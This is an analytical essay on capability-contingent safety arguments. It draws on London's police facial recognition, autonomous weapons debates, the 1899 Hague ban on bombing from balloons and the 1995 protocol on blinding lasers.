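# Capability-contingent safety arguments and what happens to them as AI improves

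## Objections that depend on what a system cannot yet do

People often object to dangerous uses of artificial intelligence because the technology works badly. They say that face-matching software picks out the wrong person, or that an autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once activated, cannot tell a soldier from a civilian. These arguments are capability-contingent, meaning that they rest on something the technology cannot yet do well and fail once it can. AI systems have improved fast, so people who relied on such arguments must look for other grounds. Governments faced a similar problem with earlier weapons when they banned bombing from balloons in 1899, blinding lasers in 1995 and anti-personnel mines in 1997. They, too, faced the question of what exactly was wrong with each weapon and whether a better version would still be wrong.

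### Three complaints about one camera

People oppose the police use of live facial recognition in London on very different grounds. The Metropolitan Police put cameras in a busy street. Software turns each passer-by's face into numbers, compares it with the faces of about 17,000 people on a watchlist, and alerts an officer when the similarity passes a threshold. The officer decides whether to stop the person. The force credits the system with about 2,500 arrests since the start of 2024, according to Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026).

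Some opponents object to the system's mistakes. In February 2024 it matched Shaun Thompson, a community worker, to a picture of his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers stopped Thompson near London Bridge, asked him to prove who he was and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give fingerprints, according to the summary of the High Court's judgment in *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026).

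Other opponents would object even if the software never matched anyone wrongly. In *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*, Garbett (2026) likens walking past the cameras to standing in an identification parade, because the police check everyone without any reason for suspicion. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, and seven other organisations raised a similar objection when they wrote to the police in Nottinghamshire. Collings (2026) writes in *EFF and Civil Society Groups Call on Nottinghamshire Police* that the technology "treats everyone as a suspect".

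Critics also fear what a good system would make possible. Big Brother Watch (2026), a civil liberties group, quotes a colonel in the French gendarmerie on a system in which "identity checks would be permanent and universal". Software that missed half the faces could not do that. Privacy International (2026) adds that people who know the police are watching may stay away from a protest. In May 2026 the Metropolitan Police placed cameras on the approaches to a march, their first use of the technology at a protest.

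The police have mostly answered the complaint about mistakes. Lindsey Chiswick, who leads on the technology for the force, told Reuters that more than 3 million scanned faces had produced 10 false alerts in the year to September 2025, and that no false alert had ever led to an arrest. (The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* gives 12 false alerts for "last year".) These figures largely answer Thompson's objection but not Garbett's, and they make Big Brother Watch's fear more realistic. The dispute is still open. The High Court rejected a challenge by Thompson and Silkie Carlo, Big Brother Watch's director, in April 2026, but in November the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) announced plans for a new statute and an independent oversight body.

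### Supposing the system works perfectly

Objections to a system can be sorted by what would remain of them if it did its task without error. Thompson's complaint would disappear, so it is capability-contingent, whereas Garbett's is a principled argument that would stand unchanged. The fear of permanent and universal identity checks is an argument from competence. The harm comes from the system working well, so the objection grows stronger as the technology improves and would be strongest if the system made no errors. The EFF has already applied this test to its own position. In *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, Guariglia (2025) writes that the EFF considers face recognition too dangerous "whether it is fully accurate or not".

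Philosophers who write about weapons draw a similar line. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins set aside "technical concerns" that would "lose their force" if AI became sophisticated enough. They keep the objections that would apply even if autonomous weapons won a just war with the fewest possible casualties on every side. This assumes more than perfect performance, because it also assumes good results. Arguments from competence still hold if a system performs perfectly, but not if its results are also good, because they concern harmful results. One example is the worry that autonomous weapons would make wars easier to start, which might well be more pressing if the weapons never hit a civilian. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2017), in *The ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems*, class this worry with threats to peace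 and security, apart from objections about the duties of commanders and the rights of victims.

The test's answer can depend on how the task is defined. Garbett counts 925 people whom London police stopped in 2025 after an alert and then took no further action against, compared with 1,130 arrests. Only a dozen or so alerts were false, so the software must have matched nearly all of the 925 correctly. A system that matched faces perfectly would have spared Thompson but left those correctly matched stops in place. If the task is instead to find people whom the police have good reason to detain, a perfect system would have prevented most of those stops as well.

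An objection that survives the test can still be answered. Thompson and Carlo argued that the force's policy left officers too much discretion over where to use live facial recognition, why, and against whom. They did not ask the court to find the technology unlawful in principle. A tighter policy could fix the problem they raised, though no improvement in the software could, and High Court judges held that the September 2024 policy was tight enough.

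### The premise that expires

A typical capability-contingent argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The system makes mistakes more often than people doing the same task.
2. A use that produces mistakes more often than people do is unacceptable.
3. Therefore this use is unacceptable.

The human baseline is how well people do the task. Better engineering can make Premise 1 false, because it describes the machines of a particular year, but it cannot refute Premise 2, which is a judgement about standards. The conclusion can therefore lose its support without anyone changing their mind about what is acceptable. Rosert and Sauer warn in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* that the claim that autonomous weapons cannot spare civilians has a "possible expiration date". Developers' inability arguments, which call an AI model safe to release because tests show it cannot do a given serious harm,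 depend on the state of the technology in the same way.

If premise 1 fails, that removes one reason against the use but does not prove the use acceptable. But an audience that has heard for years that a machine is unacceptable because it is worse than a person will tend to take that argument as an offer to accept the machine once it is better. Mark Gubrud, an early campaigner against autonomous weapons, recognizes this problem in *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, a personal essay that the International Committee for Robot Arms Control published but did not endorse. He writes that if poor discrimination were the central concern, it would justify regulation and slow deployment until the technology was good enough, rather than a ban.

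Premise 1 can also change without any change in the machine, because it depends on what people choose to count. South West Londoner's *Live facial recognition* gives the Metropolitan Police's false alert rate for 2025 as 0.56% of alerts. The force prefers to give it as 0.0003% of faces scanned, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. Both figures describe about the same small number of mistakes. Critics of autonomous weapons have this problem too, and *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* faults them for treating reliability as a simple measure.

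The choice of baseline matters as much. Gubrud compares a robot that can recognise armed people to a 500-pound bomb on the roof of a building where civilians may be sheltering. The robot looks merciful in that comparison, but it may look reckless compared with a remotely operated robot, where a person watches through the camera and decides when to fire.

### Fewer mistakes per use, more mistakes in all

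In a hypothetical case, a system makes a mistake in 8% of its uses, while people make one in 2% of theirs. Engineers halve the system's error rate every year, so it matches the human rate of 2% after two years. Over the same period its owners, encouraged by the progress, increase its use from 100 times a year to 1,000. The number of mistakes it makes each year therefore rises from 8 (8% of 100) to 20 (2% of 1,000).

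The system's error rate fell to a quarter of what it was, but its use grew tenfold, so it now makes two and a half times as many mistakes. The objection that it was worse than a person no longer holds, but the objection to the number of people it harms is stronger than before.

People would also have made 20 mistakes in 1,000 uses, as a defender of the system will point out, but perhaps nobody would have paid them to do the task that many times. At the old scale of 100 uses, they would have made 2 mistakes. The other 18 happen because the machine made the task cheap enough to do more often. Whether those 18 are tolerable depends on the value of the 980 correct uses, which an error rate doesn't measure.

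The objection about total harm is still capability-contingent, since a perfect system would make no mistakes at any scale. It stops applying later, though, and the owners partly control when. If they stop at 1,000 uses while the error rate keeps halving, the system makes 10 mistakes in the third year and 5 in the fourth, fewer than when it started. If they keep multiplying its uses by ten every two years, the number of mistakes keeps rising as long as the error rate only halves each year.

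Something like this may have happened in London. South West Londoner reports that the false alert rate fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025, while Garbett counts 3 deployments in 2020 and 231 in 2025. A rate of 87.5% is seven in eight, so with only three deployments, the 2020 figure could come from as few as eight alerts. In that case, annual false alerts rose from seven to ten or twelve while the rate fell by more than 99%.

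### Four ideas from the law of war

Arguments about weapons rely on law that predates AI. The rule of distinction in Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires the parties to a conflict to "at all times distinguish" between civilians and combatants, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Rosert and Sauer explain that a weapon can itself count as indiscriminate if its users cannot aim it at a specific military object, cannot confine its effects to such objects, or typically do not aim it although they could.

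Opponents of autonomous weapons say that a machine cannot read the subtle cues that identify a civilian, a soldier trying to surrender or a soldier too badly wounded to fight. Wood (2025) thinks this objection misreads the rule protecting these people. One reason to think so, found in Gubrud's ICRAC essay, is that the duty falls on the parties to the conflict, and a commander who knows a weapon's limits might meet it while accepting some risk of error, as commanders already do with soldiers.

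Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Applying this rule looks harder for a machine, because civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit. Gubrud points out, though, that human commanders have little objective basis for the judgement either.

Objections based on distinction and proportionality can be capability-contingent, since a weapon can get better at sparing civilians. States allowed for one such improvement in the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over an area. They exempted weapons with fewer than ten submunitions, each heavier than four kilograms, if each can detect and engage a single target and destroy or deactivate itself when it fails to find one.

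The rule against unnecessary suffering protects enemy soldiers by forbidding weapons that injure combatants more than the military purpose requires. An objection under this rule can be an argument from competence, because some weapons, such as lasers designed to blind, do the most harm when they work as intended.

Under the Martens Clause, which first appeared in an 1899 treaty, people remain protected by the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience where no specific rule applies. The clause gives principled arguments a place in the law, and opponents of autonomous weapons use it to argue that killing by algorithm offends the public conscience regardless of who is killed. Rosert and Sauer think relying on it is worthwhile but risky, because lawyers dispute the clause itself.

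### How to tell whether a prohibition lasts

A treaty rule binds the states that join the treaty, which has a text, a list of members and usually a procedure for leaving. A norm is a shared standard of acceptable conduct, whether or not it is law. Bode and Huelss treat norms on weapons as standards for when and how the use of force is appropriate, and examine how autonomous weapons can change those standards.

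Norms without legal force can work in one place and fail in another. Two London councils, Newham in January 2023 and Islington in July 2024, passed motions against live facial recognition, but neither motion bound the police. South West Londoner reports no deployments in Islington in 2025 and attributes this to the vote. In Newham, the police have used the technology 31 times since the motion passed, by Garbett's count.

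A prohibition is durable to the extent that its members stay in it, obey it and continue to agree on what it means. Withdrawals are the easiest sign to interpret, because a state that leaves a treaty normally announces it on a known date. Violations are harder to interpret, because a low count is weak evidence of durability if nobody had the means or the motive to break the rule. Also, a state that breaks the rule secretly and then denies it still wants to be seen to obey it.

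States can reinterpret a rule without withdrawing from it or openly breaking it. Amoroso and Tamburrini show how much can depend on a definition by comparing two official meanings of "autonomous". The British Ministry of Defence reserved the word in 2011 for systems that understand "higher level intent and direction", which hardly any existing weapon did. The US Department of Defense applied it in 2012 to any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. By the US definition, Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down incoming rockets, is already autonomous in practice, because its operators have only a split second to veto a shot. A state could sign a ban on autonomous weapons and, by adopting the British definition, keep almost all the weapons it owned.

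## The 1899 ban on bombing from balloons

In 1899 delegates from 26 countries met at The Hague for the first of two peace conferences. Tsar Nicholas II of Russia had called the conference in the hope of limiting armaments, and most of his government's proposals failed. The delegates did accept a proposal to ban dropping projectiles and explosives from balloons, but only for five years.

Balloons had a poor record as weapons. When Austria besieged Venice in 1849, its troops launched paper balloons carrying explosives, and some drifted back and exploded over the Austrians (Ted Richard, *Modern Attack Balloons and the 1907 Hague Balloons Declaration*, Lieber Institute, 2026). In 1899, balloons still went more or less where the wind took them.

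### From a permanent ban to a temporary one

The subcommittee on weapons first voted, almost unanimously, to ban bombing from balloons permanently. General Mounier of France thought that the bombs might hit non-combatants. Colonel Gilinsky of Russia said that armies already had enough ways of injuring each other. General den Beer Poortugael of the Netherlands imagined balloons dropping gas on troops who could not protect themselves from it, which he thought was close to treachery.

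Of these three objections, only Mounier's depended on balloons working badly. Gilinsky objected on principle, and his argument would have applied equally to a perfect balloon. Poortugael's objection would get stronger as balloons improved, because a balloon that could reliably find a sleeping regiment would do more harm than one that missed.

A week later Captain William Crozier, a US delegate who had voted for the permanent ban, asked his colleagues to limit it to five years. He agreed that the balloons of the day were unfit for war. Nobody could steer them, they carried little, and their explosives would fall "like useless hailstones" on soldiers and civilians alike. But he argued that inventors might one day produce a craft that could strike at the critical place and time in a battle. Such a weapon would decide the battle while sparing everyone elsewhere, and by shortening wars it would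 reduce their expense and suffering. Crozier said that no one had any experience of such a weapon, so delegates would be banning it permanently without knowing what it could do. If balloons still had the same faults in five years, governments could extend the ban.

The French and British delegates supported him. Gilinsky proposed a ten-year term without success, and the full committee then unanimously accepted five years. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) publishes the result as *Declaration (IV,1), to Prohibit, for the Term of Five Years, the Launching...* The declaration also covers "other new methods of a similar nature", which would include aeroplanes. It binds its parties only in wars among themselves, and stops applying to such a war if a state outside the agreement joins in.

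Crozier had put a capability-contingent argument into law, together with a date on which it would expire. The date did not quite fit the argument. If the trouble with balloons was that nobody could aim them, the ban should have lasted until somebody could. A fixed term ended it after five years even if balloons had not improved at all, and left the work of saving it to those who wanted to keep it. (People who write expiry dates into rules for AI face the same choice.)

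Captain Alfred Mahan, the American naval delegate, also argued from ignorance in the debate on gas shells, but reached a different conclusion. He argued that nobody had yet made a practical gas shell, so nobody could know whether it would be crueller than existing weapons, and he voted against any ban.

### Dangerous to bystanders, or useless to armies

In his official report, which the Lieber Institute quotes, Crozier made two objections to bombing from balloons. The bombs might hit people who had nothing to do with the fighting, and hitting them would be "of no practical advantage to the party making use of the machines". In 1899 both problems came from poor aim, so no delegate had to say which mattered more to his government.

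The conference's other votes suggest an answer. Holls (1900), in *The Peace Conference at The Hague*, records the votes on Russia's proposals to limit weapons that armies were already using or about to adopt. The delegates unanimously rejected a ban on more powerful propellants. They also rejected bans on new high explosives, by twelve votes to nine, and on explosive "mining shells" for field guns, by eleven to ten. Nine states voted to give up automatic muskets, but Russia was the only great power among them. Crozier himself announced that the United States did not think limits on military inventions helped the cause of peace. Holls, secretary to the American delegation, writes that the five-year term on the balloon ban "preserves liberty of action" in case inventors made progress.

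Expanding bullets were an exception, because they worked and the conference still banned them with no time limit. It did so over the objections of the United States and of Britain, which had been making them in India. So a majority was sometimes willing to prohibit a useful weapon, but it could not persuade the government using it to agree. The balloon ban was easier to agree on because the great powers gave up almost nothing by accepting it.

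### Renewal without the air powers

The ban expired on 4 September 1905, five years after it took effect, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives*. China had ratified it less than ten months earlier.

By the time the second Hague conference met in 1907, engineers had built airships that pilots could steer. The delegates had received reports of a German airship that flew at thirty miles an hour and a French one, *La Patrie*, that had carried the prime minister and the minister of war around Paris. Belgium proposed renewing the ban for another five years. Its delegate said renewal would refute the claim that governments had accepted the ban in 1899 only because they had no chance of using balloons.

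Lord Reay, for Britain, argued that nations could already fight on land and at sea and did not need to fight in the air as well. He warned of a new scourge more terrible than the weapons the conference was trying to restrain, and of another burden on taxpayers who were already paying for armies and fleets. Louis Renault replied for France that the law already protected churches and hospitals, whatever weapon an attacker used. Arsenals and barracks were lawful targets, and he saw no reason why an army should be free to shell them with cannon but not to bomb them from the air. He was also unwilling to give up the benefit of new discoveries that did not make war less humane.

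Italy proposed a rule that followed Crozier's reasoning more closely than his own proposal did. It would have banned bombing from any balloon that its crew could not steer, and applied the ordinary rules of bombardment to the rest. The rule needed no expiry date, because the ban would depend on whether each craft could be steered. The subcommittee approved the clause on steering by 21 votes to 8, but the final declaration left it out.

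The conference renewed the general ban by 29 votes to 8, with 7 abstentions. It also adopted a British motion to replace the five-year term with one lasting until the end of a third peace conference. Only 27 of the 44 states present signed, and France, Germany, Russia, Italy and Japan were not among them. Austria-Hungary signed but never ratified, which left Britain and the United States as the only great powers bound by the ban, according to *Hague Declaration (IV,1) prohibiting Projectiles from Balloons, 1899* on the Swedish legal database lagen.nu.

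Those who wanted something permanent got a short addition to a different treaty. Article 25 of the Hague Regulations on land warfare already forbade attacks on undefended towns and buildings, and the conference added "by whatever means" to cover attacks from the air.

### What better aircraft changed

The Lieber Institute's *Air Warfare and International Humanitarian Law* attributes the fading of the 1899 ban to rapid technical progress. This is partly right, since governments would have had little reason to refuse a renewal if there had been no airships. But technical progress doesn't explain why delegations that all knew about the same airships voted differently in 1907. France had the strongest air programme, Germany had a significant fleet and Russia was building one quickly, according to Richard's article for the Lieber Institute. All three refused to sign, while Britain and the United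 States signed despite having almost nothing that flew.

Nobody had shown that Crozier's objection no longer held. The news that impressed the delegates was about speed and steering, which have little to do with where a bomb will land. A German delegate said that the power to direct a balloon had no connection with the power to drop projectiles from it. Renault argued that the existing rules were enough and that France might want the weapon, so he did not need to argue that an airship could hit an arsenal and miss the hospital next door.

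Britain's position moved in the opposite direction from the one Crozier's argument implied. It had supported his time limit in 1899 but was the only European great power not to sign the declaration, according to the magazine Cabinet (2003). In 1907, when aircraft were much better, it asked for a longer ban than Belgium had proposed. The UK government's *International Declaration Prohibiting the Discharge of Projectiles and Explosives from Balloons* (1910) dates Britain's ratification to November 1909, four months after Louis Blériot flew an aeroplane across the Channel. Better aircraft weakened Crozier's objection but strengthened Lord Reay's, and the great powers mostly favoured whichever objection suited their existing forces.

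Military interest doesn't explain every name on the list. Denmark, Sweden and Paraguay also stayed out, though none was an air power. Japan abstained because the great military powers disagreed, and it saw little use in binding itself towards some of them while it still had to prepare for air war with the others. Germany had been willing to vote for the ban if everyone else did, but voted against it after France held out. Once a few strong states had refused, a promise from any other state was worth less, regardless of how well airships worked.

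### A ban that never applied

An Italian pilot dropped bombs from an aeroplane in 1911, during Italy's war with Turkey in Libya. Italy had not signed the 1907 declaration, so the ban did not apply. *Use of Balloons in the War between Italy and Turkey* pointed out that Article 25 did apply, because both countries had accepted it. But that article protected only undefended places. *Air War and the Law of War* (Parks, 1990) describes an undefended town in the older sense as one that an enemy army could simply occupy. It was much less clear what "undefended" meant for cities far behind the front, which aircraft could reach but an enemy army could not occupy.

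The declaration did not apply in the First World War either, because Germany, France and Russia were not parties to it. German airships and aeroplanes killed about 1,400 people in Britain, and British and French aircraft bombed German towns. None of this violated the declaration, so the lack of violations does not show that it was effective. A permanent ban might not have done much better. The 1899 ban on gas shells had no expiry date, and the main belligerents had accepted it, yet both sides were firing gas shells by 1916.

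The US Army's 1940 manual on the law of war, which the Lieber Institute quotes, described the balloon declaration as having "comparatively slight value" and denied that it restricted attacks by modern aircraft on armed forces or defended places. In May 1942 the War Department announced that the declaration "is not binding and will not be observed".

The ban is still formally in force because it was to expire at the end of a third peace conference, which never met. Nearly everyone had lost interest in it, but that interest has recently revived. Ukraine has sent balloons into Russia, some as far as Moscow, carrying explosives, attack drones and satellite positioning. Neither country is a party to the declaration, but the United States and China are. Richard recommends that the United States formally withdraw, since cheap balloons of this kind may now be worth having.

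### Whether Crozier was right

Crozier expected better aircraft to strike more precisely, sparing bystanders and shortening wars. But aircraft could be steered long before they could bomb precisely. In 1941, an official British study found that only about one in three bomber crews who reported attacking their targets had come within five miles of them. By Crozier's reasoning, this was a reason to hold back. The British government instead ordered its bombers to attack whole cities, which were large enough to hit.

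Parks collects estimates of deaths from bombing in the Second World War. In Britain, bombing killed 51,509 civilians, more than thirty times the toll of the First World War. Estimates for Germany run from about 250,000 in the two years to January 1945 to more than 600,000 for the whole war. An American survey put civilian deaths in Japan at 338,000 within a single year. These figures are rough and depend partly on definitions, because the law of war does not count workers killed inside a munitions plant as civilian casualties. Even so, the harm from bombing grew enormously as aircraft improved. Most of the improvement was in range, load and numbers, and greater accuracy would not have stopped attackers from aiming at cities, as they often chose to do.

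Crozier had also assumed that a weapon nobody could aim would be of little use. But in the same war, both sides used balloons that were no easier to steer than those of 1899. Britain released them over Germany with trailing wires to short-circuit power lines, and with incendiaries to start fires. One attack cut off electricity in Leipzig. Other balloons came down in Sweden and Switzerland, and one caused a train collision. Japan launched about 9,000 balloon bombs against North America. One killed a pregnant woman and five Sunday school students on a picnic in Oregon. The Lieber Institute notes that the Japanese balloons were meant to spread terror, which depends little on where a bomb falls.

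The precise weapon Crozier had imagined did eventually appear. American aircraft attacked the Thanh Hoa bridge in North Vietnam hundreds of times from 1965 without bringing it down, then knocked it out in a single raid in May 1972 with laser-guided bombs. An attacker can now often hit one bridge and spare the town beside it. A permanent ban, if states had obeyed it, would have ruled out these precise attacks too.

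It is less clear whether precision has reduced the total harm. Air campaigns with guided bombs have generally killed far fewer civilians than the bombing of Germany or Japan, but most were part of much smaller wars. Governments with accurate weapons can also add to the total by bombing in places where they would once have held back. Historians still disagree about how much bombing did to shorten even the Second World War.

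## The 1995 ban on blinding lasers

In October 1995, governments meeting in Vienna banned lasers designed to blind people permanently. These lasers were accurate by nature, unlike bombs dropped from balloons, which nobody could aim when delegates banned their use in 1899. The governments added the ban as Protocol IV to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty whose members work by consensus and can attach protocols on particular weapons.

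### What the laser does to an eye

The front of the eye lets in visible and near-infrared light, with wavelengths of roughly 400 to 1,400 nanometres, and focuses it on the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back. Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) says that focusing a laser beam to a small point on the retina makes it 100,000 times more intense or more, which is why a battery-powered device can destroy an eye from kilometres away. The light burns the retina, and a very short pulse can also cause a shockwave that bursts blood vessels and fills the eye with blood. Doctors cannot repair the damage. Binoculars and gunsights make the injury worse because they gather more light into the eye.

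Soldiers could do little to protect themselves from blinding lasers. In 1988 the US Air Force's advice to its crews included closing one eye. The beam is silent and arrives before anyone can blink. Goggles block only the wavelengths they are designed for, and a laser can emit several.

Armies wanted such lasers partly to overload the night sights and thermal cameras that tanks and aircraft use to find targets. They also expected to point them at people, such as snipers, artillery observers and anti-tank crews. Fear of the enemy's lasers was another motive. The US Marine Corps warned that its troops risked permanent blindness whenever they used binoculars, and asked for a laser weapon of its own. By 1995 the United States had spent more than $400 million on these weapons, by some estimates, without fully fielding any.

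### Nine years from proposal to treaty

At an international conference of the Red Cross in 1986, Sweden and Switzerland proposed a resolution declaring the use of lasers against people illegal, because it would cause unnecessary suffering. A few states interested in laser weapons opposed it, and most of the others thought the weapons were science fiction, according to Louise Doswald-Beck's *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996). She was a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and took part in the later negotiations. The conference settled for a general appeal to take care when developing new weapons.

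The ICRC then held four meetings of experts. In June 1989, soldiers, lawyers, eye doctors and laser specialists discussed whether anyone was likely to make the weapons and whether they would blind people. In the early summer of 1990, a second meeting studied the technical and medical details. In November 1990, doctors and psychiatrists compared blindness with other battle injuries, because opponents of regulation were arguing that it was no worse. The last meeting, in April 1991, included 37 officials from 22 countries. They disagreed about whether existing law already forbade blinding, but the vast majority of participants favoured a new rule.

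Governments were still hard to interest. Officials accepted that the law should protect civilians, but many struggled to believe that it limited what an army could do to enemy soldiers in battle. Doswald-Beck writes that this was even harder to accept for lasers because they were not indiscriminate and did not kill. Campaigners could not persuade these officials by arguing that the weapon would hit the wrong people.

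Supporters of a ban got an opportunity in 1993, when France asked for a conference to review the CCW. The conference was meant to tighten the rules on landmines, and only persistent Swedish pressure left room for other subjects. The ICRC published a brochure with a picture of soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War, and won support from doctors, veterans and organisations of blind people. By January 1995, 25 countries backed a protocol on lasers, and only the United States openly opposed having one. Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* quotes the US delegate, Michael Matheson, as saying that the difficulties for legitimate military lasers would outweigh "any arguable humanitarian benefits".

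### How the United States changed its position

That spring the Chinese company Norinco exhibited a tripod-mounted laser, the ZM-87, at an arms fair in the Philippines. In a sales leaflet, Norinco advertised the laser's ability to "injure or dizzy" the eyes of enemy soldiers. The US Army was preparing to buy the Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS), a rifle-mounted laser that could burn out a retina from 3,000 feet. Governments that had thought such weapons were decades away now saw two close to production.

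In May 1995 Human Rights Watch published details of ten American laser weapon programmes, five of them dormant. According to Doswald-Beck, this report, the press coverage that followed and the ICRC's own contacts prompted a high-level review at the Pentagon. In July, 51 members of Congress wrote to the Secretary of Defense, William Perry, in support of a ban.

The Pentagon approved a contract for fifty LCMS prototypes on 31 August. The next day Perry announced that the Pentagon prohibited lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" and would support negotiations. Human Rights Watch suspected that he had worded the policy to protect every existing programme, but on 5 October the Pentagon ordered the Army to stop the LCMS as well. An Army manager quoted in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Optical warfare* blamed the cancellation on the "public stigma of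 laser weapons" and insisted that the Army had never intended to use the LCMS against people.

The conference adopted the protocol on 13 October 1995, although its main talks, on landmines, had broken down. The protocol came into force on 30 July 1998.

### Why better aim does not help

The case against blinding lasers rested mainly on the rule against unnecessary suffering, which forbids injuring soldiers more than it takes to put them out of action. Human Rights Watch cited an estimate that half of wounded soldiers return to duty within fifty days, and studies of particular wars that found conventional weapons permanently incapacitated about one casualty in ten. A blinding laser that works as intended disables its victims for life, long after there is a military reason to keep them out of the fight. This objection applies even when the laser hits only lawful targets.

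The case for the ban is an argument from competence, because it objects to what the weapon does when it works. A more accurate laser would blind more of the soldiers it was aimed at, and one with a longer range could reach more soldiers. Engineers could meet the objection only by building a different weapon, a laser that did not blind people.

Other parts of the case did depend on the state of the technology. The legal test weighs suffering against military advantage, and Human Rights Watch argued both that blindness was an exceptionally severe injury and that the lasers were not much use. The LCMS had done badly in early field tests because it was too heavy, and a gunner could not easily tell whether a laser had hit anything. These were faults of the lasers available in 1995, and a much more useful laser might change the result for someone who accepts the weighing test, though not for someone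 who thinks no military purpose could justify deliberate blinding. Human Rights Watch also argued that even if the weighing test allowed blinding, the Martens Clause should rule it out because the public would find it repugnant.

### Whether it is better to be blind than dead

Defenders of blinding lasers argued that since the law lets a soldier shoot an enemy dead, it seems odd to forbid the less drastic act of blinding him. Drollette (2014) reports that supporters of the US Air Force's research described permanent blindness as no worse than burning people with napalm or blowing them up. In a 1994 legal review, the US Army added that soldiers would face lasers only at ranges where lawful weapons could already blind or kill them.

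Human Rights Watch replied that armies would use lasers to make killing easier. A soldier who has just lost his sight cannot take cover or defend himself, and an attacker who cannot tell from a distance whether the laser has worked will probably shoot as well. There might be just as many deaths, and many more blind survivors. No war has tested this prediction. It is more convincing for a tank battle than for a peacekeeping mission, where a soldier might have to choose between blinding a sniper and shooting him. Human Rights Watch itself thought lasers were most likely to be used in such missions.

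One reply relies on recovery rates rather than tactics. In the wars Human Rights Watch cites, 60% of casualties recovered completely. For a soldier under fire, the alternative to near-certain blindness is therefore some risk of death and a good chance of full recovery. Some soldiers might still prefer the laser, but the law has never treated every injury short of death as acceptable. The 1899 ban on expanding bullets left ordinary bullets legal, although they also kill.

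The 1995 rule bans blinding lasers but still allows states to kill a soldier with a laser. Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, calls this distinction "morally bizarre" but thinks it can be explained, because states had other ways to achieve the same military ends.

### What the protocol forbids

Article 1 of the United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) bans the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness "to unenhanced vision". Delegates disagreed about the phrase "specifically designed", which came from Perry's policy. The French took "specifically" to mean "exclusively", the British preferred "primarily", and the Americans said it covered any weapon with blinding as one of its functions. The ICRC argued that a ban should not depend on an ambiguous word, and the delegates wrote the American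 reading into the text. A laser built both to jam sensors and to blind people is therefore illegal.

"Unenhanced vision" means the naked eye or an eye with glasses or contact lenses, which leaves out a soldier looking through binoculars. Article 3 also exempts blinding as an "incidental or collateral effect" of legitimate military use, including use against optical equipment. Unlike a laser that damages a camera, one aimed at binoculars passes through them into the user's eyes. Doswald-Beck argues that nobody could call that injury incidental, but a government that wanted to keep an anti-optics laser could argue that it was.

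Article 2 covers lasers not designed to blind, such as rangefinders. States must take "all feasible precautions" against permanently blinding people with them, and train their forces accordingly. Britain and the United States had worried that soldiers using rangefinders might face war crimes charges, so negotiators placed the duty on governments.

Article 4 defines permanent blindness as an "irreversible and uncorrectable loss of vision" that is seriously disabling, with no prospect of recovery. It equates serious disability with visual acuity below 20/200 using both eyes, meaning the person cannot see at 20 feet what someone with normal sight can see at 200. Professor Marshall, a specialist in laser injuries, told delegates that this scale was unsuitable because it measures blurring, as in cataracts, whereas a laser destroys parts of the retina. Some delegations insisted on a number, and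 one said its weapons designers needed it.

An American soldier in the 1991 Gulf War lost the sight of his left eye after a red flash from an Iraqi bunker. If his right eye was healthy, his injury would not have met the ban's threshold for blindness, because the test measures vision with both eyes together.

The protocol also forbids states from transferring blinding lasers to anyone, but it does not forbid making or storing them. Ten states wanted a ban on production, and four opposed it, arguing that it would require verification. Austria proposed that members consult each other about suspected problems, but the conference ran out of time before agreeing on this.

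### Where dazzling ends and blinding begins

Because the ban covers only permanent blinding, states may still use dazzlers, which are lasers that overwhelm a person's sight for a short time. But Doswald-Beck writes that any laser that blinds temporarily at one distance will blind permanently at a closer one. Norinco's specifications for the ZM-87 gave a range of two to three kilometres for injuring the naked eye and ten kilometres for temporary flash blinding. In clear air, the intensity of a spreading beam falls roughly with the square of the distance, so at ten kilometres the beam would be about 11 to 25 times weaker than at the limit of its injuring range. A soldier who walked towards the laser would go from temporary blinding to eye injury even if its settings stayed the same.

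Haze, darkness and magnifying lenses also affect what a laser does to the eye. Bengt Anderberg and Myron Wolbarsht, two specialists whom Human Rights Watch quotes, thought it almost impossible to dazzle somebody in daylight without doing permanent damage. This objection to dazzlers is capability-contingent, and it would weaken if engineers built one that measured the distance to its target and reduced its power to match. The principle that armies must not deliberately blind people permanently would not change, but it would rule out fewer of the lasers they point at eyes.

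A government could also exploit the blurred line by calling a blinding laser a dazzler. Human Rights Watch (1998) warned of "blinding laser weapons in disguise" shortly before the protocol took effect. It believed the Pentagon was modifying some of its earlier blinding lasers, including one called Saber 203, for use as dazzlers. Crootof notes that American forces later used dazzlers in Iraq.

### The record since 1995

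The protocol had 111 parties in March 2025, one more than in June 2024, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' list *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*. They include China, Russia and the United States. Iran and North Korea are not parties to the convention to which the protocol belongs.

In 2015 Human Rights Watch wrote that blinding lasers "have never been produced or used in armed conflict". The claim about production is wrong unless "produced" means mass-produced. Human Rights Watch's own 1995 report lists five American laser weapons that existed as prototypes, two of which were sent to the Gulf War but not used, and Norinco had a finished product to sell. In the early 1980s Britain fitted its warships with a laser that reportedly disturbed the vision of Argentine pilots in the Falklands War. The British government described it as a dazzler and later withdrew it,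 but Doswald-Beck counts it as the only blinding laser any state has deployed.

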